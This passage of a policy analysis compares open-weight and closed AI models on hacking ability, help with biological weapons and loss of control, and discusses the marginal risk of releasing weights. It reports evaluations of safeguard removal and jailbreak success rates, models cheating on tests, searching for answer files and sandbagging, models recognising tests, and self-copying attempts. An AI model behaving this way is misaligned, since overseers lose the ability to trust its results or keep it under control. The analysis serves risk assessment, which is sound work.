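In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave the Chinese model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the scores of the leading American and Chinese models by release date, and the American line was about eight months ahead. This compares countries rather than open and closed models, but the strongest Chinese models are mostly open.

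### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was the institute's first public estimate of the lag. It covered DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June.

The first part had 70 tasks, each testing a narrow skill, such as finding flaws in software or working out how a program operates. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. There were 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

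GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. It used The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

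AISI concluded from the two parts that recent open models were four to seven months behind. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was probably longer than seven months.

The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could pay for about 70 network runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Each DeepSeek run would probably get less far,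 but the attacker may need only one to succeed.

AISI acknowledged several limits to its study, which covered only cyberattack. It had not tried to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it had probably underestimated them slightly. It used only a few simulated networks, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep following a long plan.

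In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from before those jumps. The biggest limit of AISI's results, which AISI warned about, is that they cannot be used to predict whether later open models will make the same jump.

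### Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They found K3 better than GLM-5.2 and far worse than the leading American models.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches towards a working attack. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 didn't achieve code execution on any of the flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

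On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, and the two most reliable had succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

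K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 had refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), but it never refused in ten exploit-development tasks.

The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. The comparison of abilities therefore doesn't capture that someone planning an attack might well prefer a weaker model that probably won't refuse to a stronger one that may.

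The assessment was preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. The security firm Irregular ran its own tests and reached a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models, but the firm could not verify any successes on its harder set of challenges.

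### The models that followed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's closed Fable 5.

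Outside testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly broke instructions, and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes it reaching some right answers by cheating, so testers have good reason to check how a model got a high score.

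Anthropic's researchers were more worried about GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and has an interest in this result. Stronger safeguards would not have helped for long once the weights were public.

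In December AISI tested an open model that had matched the gains in capability made in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's newest model with the closed model Anthropic released in June. AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones.

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is not meaningful with so few attempts, since a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the most difficult network, though two newer OpenAI models had. K3.1 Pro did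 not refuse any requests, and each successful attack cost about $42.

A year earlier, CAISI had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model and was behind GPT-5 at hacking. Progress since then has been very fast. But the new networks still had no human defenders, and AISI cautioned that success on them did not necessarily mean a model "could compromise a well-defended network". A weak company network is also very different from a power grid, so these results are much better evidence about the risk of crime than about the risk of catastrophe.

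### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates run from about three months to eight:

| Open model | Tester | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several fields combined | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
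| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Simulated networks | About 5 months, counting from the weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Sebastian Raschka | General ability | 93 days |

Much of the variation comes from what the testers measured. On CAISI's benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% in one mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 32% on hacking puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. An overall figure combines both kinds of result. Results also differ on whether open models lag more in hacking or overall. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, but the research group Epoch AI found the reverse for open models in general. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag than the four months Epoch AI measured for general ability since January 2026. Estimates of the general gap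 vary too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months, using other people's data, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Developers' own figures tend to be the most flattering. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old, but CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private programming test it was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6. Official testers' results can also differ slightly on the same benchmark. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench on 8 July, and the joint assessment reported 24% two weeks later.

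The size of the gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published its weights in November, so it trailed Mythos 5 by about four months counting from the service launch and five counting from the weight release. For misuse, the later date is usually more relevant, because Moonshot could control access until it published the weights.

A lag in months also doesn't show the size of the difference in ability. In July, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on CAISI's cyber scale, yet it scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. The closed models had improved greatly in between. If closed models stopped improving for a while, an open model might be almost as good while still months behind.

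### How much time defenders have

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months later. Fasano and colleagues had been preparing for models that could build complete attacks without human help, and they treated GLM-5.3 as the arrival of that ability. Epoch's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 may still have been weaker than Mythos Preview, so defenders may have had somewhat longer before an open model fully matched it.

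But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until a developer fixes it and users install the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. If fixes like these reach users slowly, the several months by which open models lag behind the best closed ones don't help defenders much.

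The lag also does little to help the small organisations that Zuckerberg worries about, which were outside Anthropic's programme. The first model of similar ability that they can use may be an open one, which attackers would get on the same day. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also cited the needs of smaller security teams when it launched GLM-5.3, and presented the model as a challenge to the restricted Mythos.

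Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027, according to Martin. AISI's range implies that they could do so early that year for some abilities.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence that criminals or states have used open models for serious attacks. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that does a lot of defence work, opens with three real intrusions carried out largely by AI. Two of them, the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025 and the Hugging Face break-in, involved closed models. In the third, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly targeted several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen does not name the model they used.

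*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reports that attackers use AI for ordinary work such as improving phishing messages, copying websites and carrying out some direct attack operations. Sanabria, a security specialist, had seen little sign by September that attackers were routinely using AI to find zero-days, which are flaws the software's developer doesn't yet know about. He thinks this is because most criminals want easy money and can still get it from flaws that are years old. If he is right, a model that is good at discovering new flaws may help a typical criminal less than that skill suggests.

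In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier view. He had written earlier that fall that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He thought that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden break. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and more reported hacks followed in October. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might not be the right word for what was coming. Many of those disclosures came from people repairing software, so they are poor evidence of attacks.

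Documented cases would also be rare if attackers were using open models quietly. Anthropic found the spying campaign because the attackers used its servers. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines leaves no record with Z.ai, and investigators may never learn which model wrote the code they find. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private use makes open models the greater worry even when they are weaker, because groups of criminals could direct teams of AI agents with nobody watching. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence about everyday crime, but it is stronger evidence against large-scale disasters, which people would notice even if nobody identified the model.

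### What each side makes of the numbers

People who oppose restrictions can point to the July tests in which Kimi K3, the most talked-about open model in the world, failed to produce a single full exploit on ExploitBench. That result made it seem reasonable for the White House to concentrate on closed models with the strongest cyber abilities. AISI took similar evidence as a warning that organisations needed to improve their defences before open models caught up, because the lag was short and had narrowed since 2025.

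Supporters of openness also welcome the short lag, because it gives defenders cheap models they can run themselves. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI risk, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They disagree about who benefits from the models' abilities, and measuring the lag won't settle that.

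*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that supporters of openness could cite Z.ai's delay, while GLM-5.3's scores gave OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, an occasion to warn about open models with cyber skills near the frontier.

The December results make it harder to justify exempting open models just because they are behind. In June the US government thought Mythos 5 sensitive enough to require a licence before any foreigner could use it. By November anyone could download a model that did about as well on AISI's networks. The lag had hardly changed since July, but open models had become much more capable. An exemption based on the lag would cover every open model as long as closed ones stayed ahead, however dangerous both became. Officials who want to regulate the danger would need to set a level of ability at which the exemption ends.

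## What tests show about biological weapons and loss of control

In July 2024 NTIA concluded that no AI model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could already find on the internet. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter adds that designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, because producing it takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Researchers have since concentrated on biology, where an attack could spread far beyond its first victims. Some AI models now give people more help than the internet does with the work done at a computer, but there is still disagreement about how much the need for laboratory work reduces the risk.

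NTIA's conclusion was about uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with other resources. The best-known experiment it cited was RAND's, which had also reassured the French commission. RAND had some teams plan a biological attack with a language model and the internet, and others with the internet alone. The plans made with a model were not significantly more viable. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the experiment had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023.

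### What each kind of test can prove

AISI tests hacking by letting a model attack a simulated network. Nobody can test a biological weapon like that, so researchers test parts of the problem.

The cheapest tests measure knowledge. AISI wrote more than 280 difficult biology questions, on which people with doctorates scored 38%. Models passed that score in early 2024, before NTIA published its report, and by late 2025 the best of them scored about 60% higher than the experts. These scores don't contradict NTIA, because a model can know more than a biologist and still tell a novice little that they couldn't find by searching patiently. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that gets the answers wrong probably can't help much, while a high-scoring model may still be useless to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

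In troubleshooting tests, the model has to work out why an experiment failed and what to do next. Troubleshooting is closer to the help a struggling beginner needs, and people usually learn it through practice. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on such questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). AISI found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than its experts, and that by mid-2025 some could also beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs. But specialists write these questions, so they already include the relevant details. A novice may leave out a crucial detail or fail to notice that the advice is wrong.

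Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers give some people a model, restrict others to the internet, and compare the results. If the participants only write plans or answer questions, the trial shows whether the model improves what they write. To find out whether it helps them carry out the work, researchers have to test them in a laboratory. Even then, the result applies only to the people, tasks and models tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies, which matters because the main trials seem to disagree.

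### Trials at a computer

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. For example, if one in ten succeeded with only the internet, about one in three would succeed with a model. AISI also confirmed in a laboratory that some instructions written by models were workable.

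*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly large effect. Ten people without scientific training answered written questions, alternately with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Overall, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. Nearly 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty.

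The models often scored better alone than the novices did when using them. The novices were apparently ignoring good advice or asking for it poorly, so uplift could grow as people get better at using models, even if the models stay the same.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, reached a more reassuring result for biology. They recruited 527 people with a little relevant education, such as one college course, but no degree in the subject, and asked them to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased frontier model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

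The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and follow-up tests no longer showed material uplift.

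This is useful evidence against the idea that any strong model would enable a student to carry out a biological attack. But the standard was strict, and a model that helped people write a plan but not revise one would not have met it. The task was also much broader than AISI's. Participants had to plan everything from getting materials to avoiding the police, so excellent advice on one step might not have improved the whole plan much. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate which would have worked.

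### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

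Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference to the main result. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model did.

Other results were slightly more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

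The trial was too small for a task this difficult. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 specialists to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report that the respondents expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

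Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that bad advice was part of why the novices failed. This matters because better models might not help much if the novices' only problem was a lack of manual skill. One task began with a choice of materials and method that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people with models got the materials right, but only 29 had used a combination that could work. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%.

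That figure is probably a best case, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the old mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Some of their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, go further. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The reanalysis makes this more plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the trial with new novices and current models.

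AISI reports from its unpublished studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in the cell-growing task. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new round of trials about every six months, and says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the trials.

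### People who already have skills

Almost all of these participants were novices, but a novice may not be the most dangerous user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that an organised group can do more with the same information than a lone person, because its members pool their skills and equipment. A state programme may gain relatively little, since its scientists are already capable, but a small improvement to a large programme could still matter a great deal. GovAI wants researchers to start designing trials with experts, which would be harder to run.

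In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that worried the company, and it blocked the conversations (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The cases show that trained people are already asking models for help with sensitive work, but not that anyone was building a weapon. The developer of an open model could not produce a similar report about people who run the model themselves.

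### What open models know and refuse

The large trials of novices all used closed models or mixtures of models, so the evidence on open models comes mainly from testing how well they answer questions and whether they refuse. OpenAI made the most direct attempt to measure the worst case in August 2025, when it tested its gpt-oss models before release. James Zhang's study of pre-release testing reports that the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang says OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities already available, and went ahead. The addition was probably small, because other open models performed about as well.

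An independent safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, found that the model's abilities were close to those of closed models but it refused fewer dangerous requests. In July, CAISI found a similar difference in refusals for GLM-5.2, which answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its test measured how readily the model answered, not uplift. It also did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.

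The widest comparison is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, an American developer, tested its own open model, Beam, and 12 others. These are the scores for Beam and Kimi K3 on four sets of questions:

| Test | Human specialists | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
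| Laboratory work with viruses | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% |

All 13 models scored higher than the specialists on the questions about dangerous pathogens. Open models are now capable enough to be a concern, at least in practical knowledge.

Reflection also gave the models 398 high-risk requests that they should have refused. Muse Glimmer refused 77%, Beam 65% and the larger gpt-oss model 61%. None of the other ten refused more than 36%. All 13 answered nearly every harmless question. Some developers have evidently worked much harder on refusals than others. In another test, models working as agents tried to design DNA orders that would pass suppliers' safety checks. Kimi K3 did best, averaging 46% of the marks. The test used only ten DNA sequences, AI models marked the results, and nobody ordered any DNA.

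Before releasing Beam, Reflection ran a planning trial with 20 novices to test whether the model helped more than Kimi K3 with a virus that could be used as a weapon. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was too small to give statistically significant results. Because the trial was designed to compare Beam with another open model, even a clear result would not have shown whether either model helps more than the internet does, which is what NTIA had asked about in 2024.

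Governments have not published much on this either. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July, they concentrated on hacking.

The null result of Active Site's laboratory trial offers limited reassurance about open models, because the best of them are probably more capable than the closed models that failed to help novices finish. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, four months after the trial ended.

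The evidence supports calling the danger from open models serious for knowledge and advice, because these models can now answer practical questions better than many specialists and most of them rarely refuse. It is unknown whether that help would let someone complete a weapon they otherwise could not. The added danger from the models of 2023 could fairly be called remote, but nobody has shown that this is true of the open models of late 2026, and the developers of some closed models have been unable to show it for theirs. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

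### Loss of control

Evaluators know more about models' ability than about the other two conditions for a loss of control, tendency and opportunity. AISI tests whether models can complete simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers. The models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models could also deliberately do badly on a test when AISI prompted them to, which would let a model hide what it can do. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves or deliberately doing badly on tests without being asked.

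The 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's and Meta's models make that last finding less reassuring. They were real failures of control, though they happened during security tests. They are evidence that capable models can get past weak barriers while pursuing a task, but weaker evidence that models have a lasting goal of escaping.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which also makes it hard for evaluators to measure how models tend to behave. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. More tests of the same kind won't solve this, because the model may recognise those too.

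There has been much less of this work on open models, and some of the best evidence comes from tests of something else. While checking the records of its biology tests, Reflection found that Beam and another open model, Inkling 1T, had searched their test environments for information about how their work would be marked. Beam looked for files that might contain the expected answers. The models found nothing useful, but they were doing more than the task required. GLM-5.3 has gone further, breaking instructions and getting some correct answers by cheating.

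*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is one of the few tests of a leading open model specifically for misalignment and awareness of being tested. Agarwal ran Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's service, with step-by-step reasoning and the company's filter switched on, and on another company's servers, with neither. Testing both setups is sensible because people will use an open model in many ways, and a model that behaves well in one setup may not in another. But this is a single audit by a little-known group, and it did not compare Kimi K3 with the most capable closed models.

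Reflection rates Beam's effect on loss of control as "Limited", which under its framework means that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. We can therefore learn little from the rating about how dangerous those models are as a group. Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control out of their framework, citing a lack of evidence, but so few people are looking for evidence that its absence is not very informative.

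An unsupervised copy of a model differs from a hosted one mainly in the opportunities it has. Someone can run a copy at home or on rented machines, give it a bank account and internet access, and then stop monitoring it, with no hosting company to notice or switch it off. An open model can also be copied more easily because its weights are already available to download, while a closed model would have to steal its own weights from a guarded server before it could run elsewhere.

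However, the largest open models need a lot of expensive hardware, which makes it hard for a runaway copy to hide or multiply. A closed model inside a leading laboratory may also have more opportunities to do harm than an open one on a stranger's server, because it may be more capable and have access to the systems that developers use to train its successors. Unsupervised copies of open models seem more likely to cause many small incidents than one irreversible takeover, at least while the most capable models remain closed.

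The evidence supports rating failures of control that people can still contain as a serious risk, because such failures have already happened, though the best-documented cases involve closed models. The risk of a permanent loss of control is unknown. Tests show that some of the abilities it would require are improving, but they can't yet show whether a model would use them. Almost nobody has run such tests on the copies of open-weight models that developers can't monitor.

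## Whether publishing weights adds to the danger

Open models can now attack weak company networks and answer practical questions about viruses better than many specialists. Publishing them may not make the world more dangerous, though, because an attacker might be able to do the same with a closed model, an older open one or the internet. NTIA and the French commission therefore considered only marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do. This works reasonably well for one release, but judging each release this way can lead to approving a long series that nobody would have approved together.

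### The six-step test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned marginal risk into a test. Most of the 25 authors were academics, though a few worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted a method that computer security experts use to analyse threats, and asked anyone assessing the misuse of open models to take six steps:

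1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe how serious the threat already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, perhaps with AI.
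6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For example, an open model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the model adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test's steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also applied the test to two threats. They rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. They found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because people can adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop.

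The question of marginal risk caught on quickly. Supporters and critics of openness could both accept it, and the paper appeared while NTIA was preparing its report. By May 2024 the six steps were in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of the Columbia Convening meeting. Concordia AI and Z.AI later made marginal risk part of their framework.

The test also suits developers who want to publish, because their critics have to supply the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues were careful to say that a study could be incomplete without being flawed, though it would not show an added risk by itself. But it is easy to conclude that there is no added risk because nobody has shown one, and the French commission came close to doing so when it found no evidence that open models were worse.

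Kapoor and colleagues also said their test was not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They left out AI takeover.

### Ten negligible releases

The main objection to judging releases this way is that small increases in risk add up. Tse and colleagues repeat a warning from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that successive releases can greatly increase total risk even when each one looks acceptable.

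Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 a year before any release, and that regulators treat any increase of less than 25% as negligible. Ten developers then publish one model each, and each release raises the chance by 20%.

| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack (invented) | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
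| 1 | 0.120% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.144% | 20% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.249% | 20% | 149% |
| 10 | 0.619% | 20% | 519% |

If regulators compare each model only with the one before, all ten pass because each increase in risk looks too small to stop. After the ten releases, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 160 a year, more than six times what it was at the start. If regulators instead compared each model with the starting point, the second would already fail.

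The real increases could be much smaller, and better defences could offset some of them. But developers do reason this way. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models before publishing it, and Reflection did the same with Beam. Both comparisons were reasonable, but the next developer can now include gpt-oss and Beam in its own baseline. Comparing open models with the best closed ones causes a similar problem. As long as closed models keep improving, even a very capable open model will look unremarkable if it is a few months behind them.

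A fixed starting point has a drawback too. Nobody can recall the first nine models, so blocking the tenth would only keep the yearly chance at 0.516% instead of letting it rise to 0.619%. The tenth developer could fairly complain that regulators were blaming it for what the other nine had done. Marginal risk is the right measure of what withholding one model would achieve, but the wrong one for a policy that will apply to every model in the series.

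A government could use both measures. It could decide in advance how much total danger it will accept, compare each new model with what people could do on a fixed date, and become stricter as the total approaches the limit. Tse and colleagues make the milder proposal that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release. This seems too weak, because no single developer is responsible for the total, and a developer that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't.

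### Why safeguards come off

A closed model adds less danger than an equally capable open one only if its safeguards work better. Safeguards on open models are weak for reasons that have little to do with how careful the developer was. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that filters on a model's inputs and outputs are separate from the model, so anyone who runs an open model can leave them out.

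Refusals are trained into the model itself, but a little more training can undo them. A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then trains it to refuse certain requests. The second stage changes how the model responds but leaves most of that knowledge in place. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five that researchers had specially hardened, and removed the safeguards from every one while keeping most of its general ability.

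People already routinely alter open-weight models to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of these altered text models have been published. Companies can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data.

Casper and colleagues conclude that people can undo the safeguards on any open model with enough effort. A developer can therefore only hope to increase the effort required. That effort is hard to estimate because inventors tend to overrate their own protections. Hossain and colleagues note that researchers often claim their published methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but that the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

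### Leaving the knowledge out

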